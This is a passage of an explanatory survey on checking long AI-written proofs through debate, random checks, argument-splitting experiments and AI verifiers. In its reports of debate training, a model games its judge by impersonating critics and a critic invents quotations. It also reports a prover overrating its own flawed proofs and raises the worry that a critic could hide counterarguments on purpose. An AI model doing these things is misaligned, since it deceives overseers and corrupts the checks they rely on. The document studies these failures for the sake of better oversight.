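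An earlier version of the theorem contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and they are now co-authors.

Barnes commented on the first version of the protocol beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of it. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it did not solve the original examples. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so she saw the difficulty as recognising the honest arguments among them. She also noted that the stability condition excluded any proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving agreed that the protocol had not settled how serious the problem was in practice. He told another reader that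 Bob must know what Alice knows, since a stronger or very different model might be able to hide things from Bob.

Barnes's objection still largely holds for mathematics. The corrected definition allows a proof that needs every step, but with a ρ so large that debate has little or no advantage over random search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Buhl and colleagues also wrote their safety case with prover–estimator debate in mind. In a summary, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind and lists obfuscated arguments among the problems to solve.

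### Random checks of a single system

Debate also requires two systems of similar ability and an incentive for one of them to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can sometimes manage with one system and random checks. Suppose an AI system's conclusion depends on its answers to 10,000 questions that call for human judgement, and would be the same even if 1 per cent of those answers were wrong. The system first sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers, so that it can't change them later. It then uses established cryptographic methods to prove that the conclusion follows from those answers. Finally, the judge picks 200 of the questions at random and asks people to answer them.

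If more than 1 per cent of the system's answers are wrong, 200 checks will miss every error only about 13 per cent of the time, and further checks reduce this risk. The judge would need the same number of checks even if there were ten million questions.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol can certify every argument by checking only small parts of it. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues propose making tasks more tolerant of error by asking several people each question and taking the majority view. That would help with careless mistakes but not with those that most people make. In the software inspection experiments, for instance, seven teams missed the same three faults. Debate has a similar weakness because, as Irving notes, the theory assumes that a full check by people would give a safe answer if one were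 feasible.

These protocols have not gone far beyond the limits that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. They thought a judge could trust an argument if it was small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to still hold despite a few flaws. Long mathematical proofs meet neither condition, but they can still be checked efficiently if the author writes out every step. Papers for human readers rarely include every step.

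### Rejecting a proof before anyone finds the bad step

*Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* opens with a reviewer who suspects a fatal error but has to find an explicit one to reject the proof convincingly. For several days in 2010, readers of Deolalikar's manuscript were in much the same position. They had the XORSAT objection but had not agreed on a faulty step. In the debate about Lemma 23.8, where Alice has to name the first mistake, a critic with only this objection would lose.

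Prover–estimator debate would suit such a critic better. Aaronson's $200,000 offer amounted to giving the whole proof a very low probability of being correct without judging its individual steps, and Bob, the estimator, may do the same. But he could also do this for a correct proof, and the scores in the two cases would differ only slightly. The judge therefore needs a separate reason to think the proof is flawed, which the "proves too much" test can provide.

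A critic who uses the test makes two claims. The first, that the other statement is false, was easy to check in 2010. The second, that every step of the original argument also applies to the other case, is much harder to check because it concerns the entire manuscript. The author is in a better position than the critic to address this second claim. As Aaronson argued in 2010, someone with a sound proof should know why it does not apply to XORSAT.

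The judge can therefore ask the author which step uses a property that XORSAT lacks. If the author cannot name one, it seems reasonable to reject the argument even though nobody has found the flaw. If the author does name a step, the debaters can argue about that step instead of all 102 pages. This is roughly what happened when Deolalikar answered the XORSAT objection and a commenter called his answer circular. An AI system might respond by naming a long passage where the flaw is just as hard to find, so the judge should insist on a step short enough to check.

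A dishonest critic could also claim that a sound proof proves too much. The judge should therefore accept such an objection only if it is much easier to check than the proof. Williams's sign-flipping argument meets this condition, but Simpson's objection to Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, though correct, does not.

A refuted proof may still have a true conclusion, so a developer who uses the test in training should withhold the reward for the proof but not reward the claim that the theorem is false.

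## Experiments that split an argument among people who see only parts

Debate and random checking both assume that someone who sees one small step can judge it correctly, and that correct verdicts on the steps add up to a correct verdict on the whole argument. Ought, a research organisation interested in using machine learning for reasoning, began testing these assumptions with people in 2018.

Ought called the idea factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* asks readers to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 equally able assistants, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. The second layer alone could put in 2,500 hours of work, though nobody would work for more than 15 minutes. If people can solve hard problems this way, developers can record the small contributions, train a model to imitate them, and run the model many times. But each contributor has to do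 useful work without knowing the whole problem.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used published film reviews. A staff member read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. Even if the claim was false, the same person then built an argument for it from a few subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second reader added quotations to undermine each step.

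The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and a few short quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if the combined estimate for every step was above a threshold.

Without an argument, people guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With the full arguments for 49 claims, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. They were therefore right about 34 claims, compared with 25 if they had rejected everything. However, Ought chose the threshold and the method of combining estimates after seeing the data. Another plausible setting would have accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Judges did almost as well with simpler arguments that had quotations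 but no subclaims, so the experiment did not show that splitting an argument further helps.

Ought examined those nine false claims and found that in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The person writing the rebuttals could only quote the review, so they could not point out that evidence was missing.

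In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting evidence was quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This was clear from remarks throughout the review, but it was hard to show with one short quotation.

Twelve true claims also failed, and six of them had ambiguous or indirect evidence. One reviewer, for example, conveyed a good opinion of a film through a paragraph about its heroine's small humiliations, in which no single sentence expressed much approval. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the failures.

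Requiring every step to pass also rejects a larger share of sound arguments as arguments get longer. If a panel approves each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently, a sound four-step argument passes about 66 per cent of the time, and a fifty-step one about 0.5 per cent. Lowering the threshold lets through more arguments, both sound and flawed.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought first split up tasks and later switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes one of the task-splitting experiments. In autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that one of them could have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each person worked for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total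 and solved four.

On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people left a single wrong line in the code. Together they spent nearly seven hours, but none of them had enough time to understand the whole program and find the mistake.

One player recalled receiving ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had already isolated a small job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the puzzle, as finding a bug often did. If this holds more generally, checking work may be harder to split up than producing it, because a checker doesn't know in advance how much of the surrounding work matters.

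This experiment was exploratory, and its players were inexperienced. Goldhaber thought it supported few conclusions, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the poor results.

### Judging summaries of a book without reading it

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Labellers compared alternative summaries at various levels, and the researchers trained the model on their preferences. The labellers judged each summary only against the text it directly condensed. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

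The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Ratings were also clearly lower for whole books than for any of the separate tasks, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary.

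In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeller one level up would see that summary instead of the passage, and under the rules should count a faithful repetition of the mistake as accurate.

Some of what matters in a novel is not in any one part. A detail in a mystery may not matter until ten chapters later. Resentment between two characters may be one of the book's main themes but build up through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary. Each labeller could therefore approve a good summary of a chapter, and the book's summary could still leave out the theme.

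### Newer experiments with AI workers

In more recent experiments, AI models have mostly replaced the human workers. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways that splitting a long text can lose information. The parts may not contain enough to answer the question, the workers may misread their parts, or the model that combines their reports may combine them badly. If a system keeps 90, 90 and 80 per cent of the possible score at these three stages, it keeps about 65 per cent overall.

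One of their tasks shows how combining the workers' answers can fail even if every worker is right. Suppose the workers must find the second-smallest number in a list, and one has 3, 8 and 12 while the other has 5, 6 and 9. If each reports the second-smallest number in their own part, the combiner receives 8 and 6 but not the correct answer, 5. If each reports their two smallest numbers, the combiner receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the workers' instructions in this way, which improved the results.

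With texts of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), splitting generally helped models find numbers, answer questions and write summaries, because reading everything at once made them less reliable. It did not help them identify a character whose name the experimenters had removed from a script, since the clues were spread across many scenes. Overlapping neighbouring parts made little difference. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may handle much longer texts before splitting becomes worthwhile, but no model can use a clue from a scene it has not received.

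A proof can be split by what each step relies on instead of by length. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that models detected errors more accurately when they checked a step against only the earlier statements it used than when they saw the full solution. Showing a checker less of the proof can therefore help, as long as the checker sees everything the step depends on.

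Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, gave an AI agent access to the whole proof but made it justify one step at a time and record every earlier result and outside theorem the step used. On 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, the agent rejected all ten flawed ones and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. The same model, reading one sentence at a time without these records, rejected nine of the flawed proofs and accepted nine of the valid ones. Both methods judged 18 proofs correctly, and the records mainly made the agent stricter.

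The agent rejected the three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. One proof, for instance, divided by matrix entries that the stated conditions allowed to be zero but that specialists in the field take to be positive. That convention appeared nowhere in the proof, so giving the agent more pages of it would not have helped.

### Faults that no single part contains

Differing conventions for mathematical terms become more dangerous when different people check different parts of a proof. Suppose one reader confirms that a quantity is "positive", following a mathematical tradition in which the word includes zero. Another reader takes the word to mean greater than zero and approves a later step that divides by the quantity. Both have checked their own part correctly, but the proof may divide by zero.

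The person or program that splits a proof can also change it. *FaithSieve* (2026) instructs the model that does the splitting not to correct errors and to keep words such as "only", "exists" and "unique". A further check looks for dropped assumptions, altered constants and rewording that makes a step look better justified than it was. Without such rules, the model might repair a gap while splitting the proof, and the checkers would approve a step the author never wrote.

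Other faults concern how the parts fit together. If one reader confirms that Lemma A follows from Lemma B, and another confirms that B follows from A, both are right, but the argument is circular. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) lists further ways in which individually plausible sections can fail together: a section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, the notation may change between sections, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may not be the intended theorem.

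Google researchers built a system that writes long proofs and checks them in two stages. A local reviewer compares each section with its assignment and with the sections it depends on. A global verifier then reads the assembled proof, and if it finds a fault between two sections, it has to identify both. With the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system proved 54 per cent of 300 research-level theorems, according to an automated grader, while the model alone proved about 30 per cent. The system also generated and criticised many alternative proofs, so the improvement can't be credited to the checking alone.

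### What the readers of 2010 could do

Deolalikar's readers were also each expert in only part of the material, but they could open any page, choose the parts they knew and question one another. Tao needed this freedom to discover that the proof's key property was undefined. A reader given only one chapter could reasonably have assumed that another chapter defined it.

Group discussion can fail if people don't mention what only they know. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) asked groups to choose between three places of refuge. Everyone knew that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to one of them, a hill. Only one member knew that the river was almost up to the bridge leading to another, and only one knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. The hill was the right choice, but the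 group could work this out only by pooling such facts.

Across three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4 per cent of the time. On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of AI models averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single models with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many such experiments, which found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone has than facts only one member has.

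Most of the AI groups' failures came from facts nobody had shared, since the groups did much better when the rules required sharing. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 models chose correctly 3.7 per cent of the time in open discussion and 92.6 per cent when each model had to disclose all its facts at the start. They reached 80 per cent when each had to contribute one or two facts, give a reason why the group's favoured option might be wrong, and summarise the remaining doubts before voting.

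The readers in 2010 had an easier version of this problem. They differed in expertise, but they all had the same manuscript, so one reader could direct a specialist to the right page with a single comment. People who each see only a fragment cannot look up what a colleague forgets to mention.

Specialists can sometimes help without talking to each other. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider multiple-choice questions in which each answer belongs to a different speciality. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist chosen at random rules out one wrong answer. An AI system that is right 70 per cent of the time will pick the excluded answer in a third of its mistakes, or 10 per cent of all cases. An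 evaluator who sees that 10 per cent can multiply it by three to get the error rate, and so estimate the system's accuracy at 70 per cent without knowing any of the correct answers.

This method measures how reliable a system is on average but does not show whether a particular answer is right. It also requires the possible answers to divide neatly between specialities, and the possible flaws in a proof seldom do.

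Outside mathematics, the parts of an argument may be matters of opinion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Splitting the argument still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but doubts about different parts may have a common cause, which makes the verdicts hard to combine.

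### How to split an argument more safely

Before organisers split an argument among readers, they should get the author to define the important terms and state any conventions, then give every reader the same list. A reader who needs a different meaning to make a step work should report that as a possible gap. If the author can't define a term, as happened with Deolalikar's key property, the argument is not ready to split.

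Somebody also has to check that the parts fit together. Each part should come with a list of what it assumes and what it establishes, so that a reader can compare one part's assumptions with another's results. Twenty parts make 190 possible pairs, but only pairs in which one part relies on the other need this comparison. Projects that use a proof assistant can divide work more safely because the software checks these connections. When an argument is written in ordinary prose, a person or a model has to check them, and should be able to ask for more context when the list is not enough.

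Some readers should consider the whole argument. Without checking every line, they can look for missing cases and circular reasoning, apply the "proves too much" test and compare the conclusion with the original question. This brings back some of the work that splitting was meant to save. If a full reading takes 50 times as much work as judging one part, as it did for the novels, adding one full reading for every 50 judgements of parts would roughly double the total work. It would also show how often readers of the parts approve something that a reader of the whole rejects. Such comparisons would help to answer which tasks can usefully be split, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question.

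## Experiments with debate before a less expert judge

In the experiments on splitting arguments, people and AI models who saw only one part often missed what the rest contained. Debate adds an opponent who has seen the whole argument and has a reason to tell the judge what is missing. Since 2022, researchers have measured whether this helps judges choose the right answer. By late 2026, debate had modestly helped people who knew little about the subject. It had helped AI judges in some experiments and made no difference or misled them in others. No published study appears to have tested debate with expert human judges, although specialists would probably judge any debate about a research proof.

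### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three short turns, and then chose again.

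These judges chose correctly 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent afterwards. Carro and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question the adviser. The accuracy of judges who had an adviser fell from 51 to 49 per cent.

The improvement from debate looks larger than it is. The debate group started well below 50 per cent, so guessing the second time would also have raised its accuracy. After the debate, the group was about nine points more accurate than people who had consulted an adviser, but with roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could produce a gap of that size. An earlier experiment makes the finding more credible. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63 to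 70 per cent with debate and fell from 61 to 60 per cent with a single adviser, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, the combined verdict was right 46 per cent of the time before the debate and 65 per cent afterwards, the best result for people in the study. Letting the judges discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

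AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although this drop could be due to chance. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, and a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18 per cent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent but did not help panels of seven copies of one model.

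### Training a model through debate

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. A model trained against an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In some runs the model, as Alice, submitted solutions straight to the judge. In others it also played Bob, a critic who was rewarded whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer.

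Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more than the small gain of two points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when a model has passed its peak, so a method that keeps accuracy at its peak is much safer to use.

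Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limiting his critiques to 150 words solved this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. The researchers concluded that debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players. They also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

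Results for proofs could be better or worse than these. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle gap. But the judge in this experiment had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. A judge of proofs could stop once Bob had established a gap that Alice could not repair.

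### Why so many experiments hide a text

To test debate, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer alone but that the researchers know the answers to. The easiest way to get such questions is to hide information from the judge. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that take roughly 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

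In the first experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for rival answers in one or two turns, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer exchanges in which the judge could take part. They hired members of New York University's debating team, who worked several hours a week over several months. According to *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about this research, judges eventually reached about 84 per cent accuracy, around ten points more than with a single adviser. They still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

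In the next study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models. People who read the debates answered 88 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. AI judges scored 76 per cent with the debates and 48 per cent without them. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which is encouraging because they could also have been better at misleading them. When judges had a single adviser instead of a debate, they agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts.

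In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could read the whole question. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

The difference between the two kinds of task explains much of this. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a crack in the hull before sailing. One debater can quote the sentence in which she inspects it, and a judge who knows the quotation is genuine can answer from that sentence alone. But quoting the faulty estimate in Babai's paper on comparing networks would have told its readers nothing new, because they had it in front of them. They needed someone to redo the calculation. In a debate about a proof, the critic has to supply that kind of reasoning, and the judge has to be able to follow it.

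Hiding the story from the judge also limits how long a debate can usefully last, because each turn reveals more of the text. Eventually the judge could ignore the debaters and read the story.

The experiments also don't narrow the dispute to one small step, which is the feature of debate that matters most for very long arguments. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a simpler practice in which the judge reads a single transcript and weighs the entire argument. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle but to make some questions extremely laborious or even impossible to settle. Success with such transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a judge could settle a thousand-page proof by ruling on one inference.

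### When the judge can read everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes experiments that are closer to checking a proof. They used programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

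The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

The pairs that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

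A critic of a computer program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that one case. Tardos's function was a similar counterexample for Blum's proof, but many gaps in proofs have none, because the disputed claim is true and only the reason given for it is inadequate.

The test closest to proof checking is in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026). Its 28 questions included problems that call for a formal proof in Lean, along with programming tasks and puzzles. Arcadia, a safety research group, generated up to 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with a weak AI judge. This imitated what training would reward without the computation needed to train the models.

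Without a critic, favouring the solutions this judge rated highest sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding a critic generally raised it, but choosing the critic's most persuasive objections instead of typical ones made almost no difference. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy on the programming tasks and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs the proposer then won more often while being right less often. Giving the model more time to think helped more than debate did on the Lean proofs.

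The experiment was small, and the judge had to give its verdict at once, without working through the proof. Still, the result is a reason for caution about relying on an author's replies when the judge is weak, because such a judge may notice only that the author has answered. Wiles's and Nelson's replies helped their critics find or confirm errors, but those critics were experts who could recognise an inadequate answer.

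None of these experiments used a long research proof, partly because difficult arguments with reliable labels are scarce. Elasky and colleagues report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that they abandoned several sets of problems after finding too many wrong labels. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) is a better starting point. It contains long worked solutions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, some of them flawed, with notes that mark the specific errors. Experimenters could use these notes to check whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason.

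Researchers also need models that can defend a wrong answer well. A project at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge debates about code, so the judges' disadvantage was a real lack of skill rather than a text hidden from them. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the team dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because models at the time could not argue well enough for incorrect answers to easy questions.

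### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

Most of these studies report how often the judge is right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for training. In their trials on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it asserted would be right just as often without providing any oversight. If the system started to lie, this judge would believe the lies too.

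Their benchmark measures how much better a system scores when it argues for the truth. Let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system argues for it, and *q* the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system argues for that instead. The advantage of truth is

log *p* − log *q*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the advantage is zero. A negative value would mean the method rewards lying.

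Sudhir and colleagues tried the benchmark on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model as judge and a calculator that only the debaters could use. Debate favored truth more than any other method they tested. Consultancy did worse than leaving the judge alone, apparently because conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. This weakens the evidence for debate from the many studies that mainly show it beats consultancy, since a judge who hears both sides should do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time.

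The benchmark requires researchers to instruct a model to argue for the false answer. Its designers acknowledge this as a weakness, because such a model may lie less skilfully than one with its own reasons to deceive.

### Debate compared with collective checking

Debate and collective checking both depend on someone finding a flaw and convincing others, but they organise this differently.

| Feature | Debate | Collective checking |
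|---|---|---|
| Number of critics | Usually one, assigned to every argument | Any number of volunteers, often none |
| Reward for finding flaws | Critic usually scores when the judge rejects the argument | No fixed reward |
| Author's duty to answer | Set by the rules; some versions allow no reply | None; Wiles answered within a day, Deolalikar promised fixes |
| Who decides | A judge who knows less than the debaters | Expert readers informally, or a journal's editors |
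| If nobody locates the error | The argument usually wins | Readers can withhold judgement for years |

The strongest reason to prefer debate is that every argument gets a critic. OpenAI could have assigned an AI critic to every October manuscript that lacked a Lean proof, including those that no specialist has time to open. This need not be expensive, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit.

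When the critic is rewarded for every rejection, a successful false objection earns the same reward as a true one. Bob, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even though his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues' format seems better suited to proofs because it lets the critic agree with the author and still win.

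Mathematicians can also decline to accept a proof without identifying its error, as many have done with Mochizuki's. But most versions of debate require a winner, which favours the author of an obfuscated argument. The New York University project let judges stay at 50 per cent if neither side had made a complete case. This is closer to what mathematicians do, but a judge who is often undecided gives the developer little to train on.

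The main objection to debate is that the critic may not be independent, because the author and critic are often copies of one model and may have the same blind spots. An author that reviews its own work will already have removed many of the errors it can recognise, and its copy is likely to miss those that remain. When Elasky and colleagues' critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one, which fits this concern. Copies can still catch some of each other's mistakes, however, and a critic that finds half the flaws in a paper is useful if nobody else will read the paper.

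A critic might also find a flaw and not report it. Buhl and colleagues worry that during training a model could deliberately avoid good counterarguments to keep people from learning of them. They suggest training the critic further while leaving the author unchanged. If the author then starts losing many more debates, the critic had probably been withholding good counterarguments.

Using critics from several companies should reduce the overlap, but perhaps by less than one would hope. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model to satisfy its own judgement produced wrong answers that judges from three model families all accepted. Human specialists differ from AI models in more ways than the models differ from each other, so a developer could make the critics more varied by letting specialists submit objections to the same judge and paying them for each one it upholds.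 This would help only with papers that specialists were willing to read.

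## AI models as checkers of written proofs

A critic in a debate is useful only if it can tell a sound proof from a flawed one. To measure this, researchers ask a model to judge a proof written in ordinary language and compare its verdict with mathematicians' verdicts. In early 2025 some AI graders gave nearly half marks to almost worthless proofs. By the end of that year the best model agreed with people about competition proofs as often as people agreed with each other. But in two 2026 tests on research mathematics, models missed more than a quarter of the known errors.

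### Ways to ask for a check

The simplest way to use a model as a checker is to ask it to grade the whole proof, either as pass/fail or on a scale from 0 to 7, as in mathematical olympiads. Some tests also give the model a correct solution and a marking scheme. A grade doesn't show whether the model found the real flaw, so a developer may ask it to label every step or to identify the first wrong one, which a person can then inspect.

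A model's answers vary from run to run, so developers often repeat the check. They can take a majority vote or reject the proof if any run reports a flaw. Suppose a proof omits a case and 3 of 16 runs report it. A majority vote would accept the proof, and the stricter rule would reject it. But the stricter rule also rejects a sound proof if even one run reports a flaw that isn't there. To reduce these false alarms, a second model can check whether each reported flaw is real, which is usually easier than finding one.

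### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a prover against a verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks in training. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

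The verifier could earn that reward in full without finding a real flaw. If a proof deserved 0 because it left out a case, the verifier could score it 0 and report an algebra error that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. Since the meta-verifier supplied the ratings, part of the rise may only show that the verifier had learned to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

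Next they trained a prover, using the verifier to judge its work. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The prover's reward therefore weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. For a fatally flawed proof, the prover received 0 if it called the proof perfect and 0.24 if it described the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1, so the best strategy was to repair as many flaws as possible and report the rest.

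As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. In the last two rounds of training, software did all the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws it reported. A proof received a low score if enough of the reports giving it that score held up, and a 1 if no run found a genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues say that in spot checks the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every run misses a flaw, the proof is labelled correct, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

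For the hardest competition problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90, and accepted its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs that solved a problem completely had passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. This is good evidence that the checks work on competition problems, which have fairly short solutions and need little specialist knowledge.

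### Missed errors and false alarms

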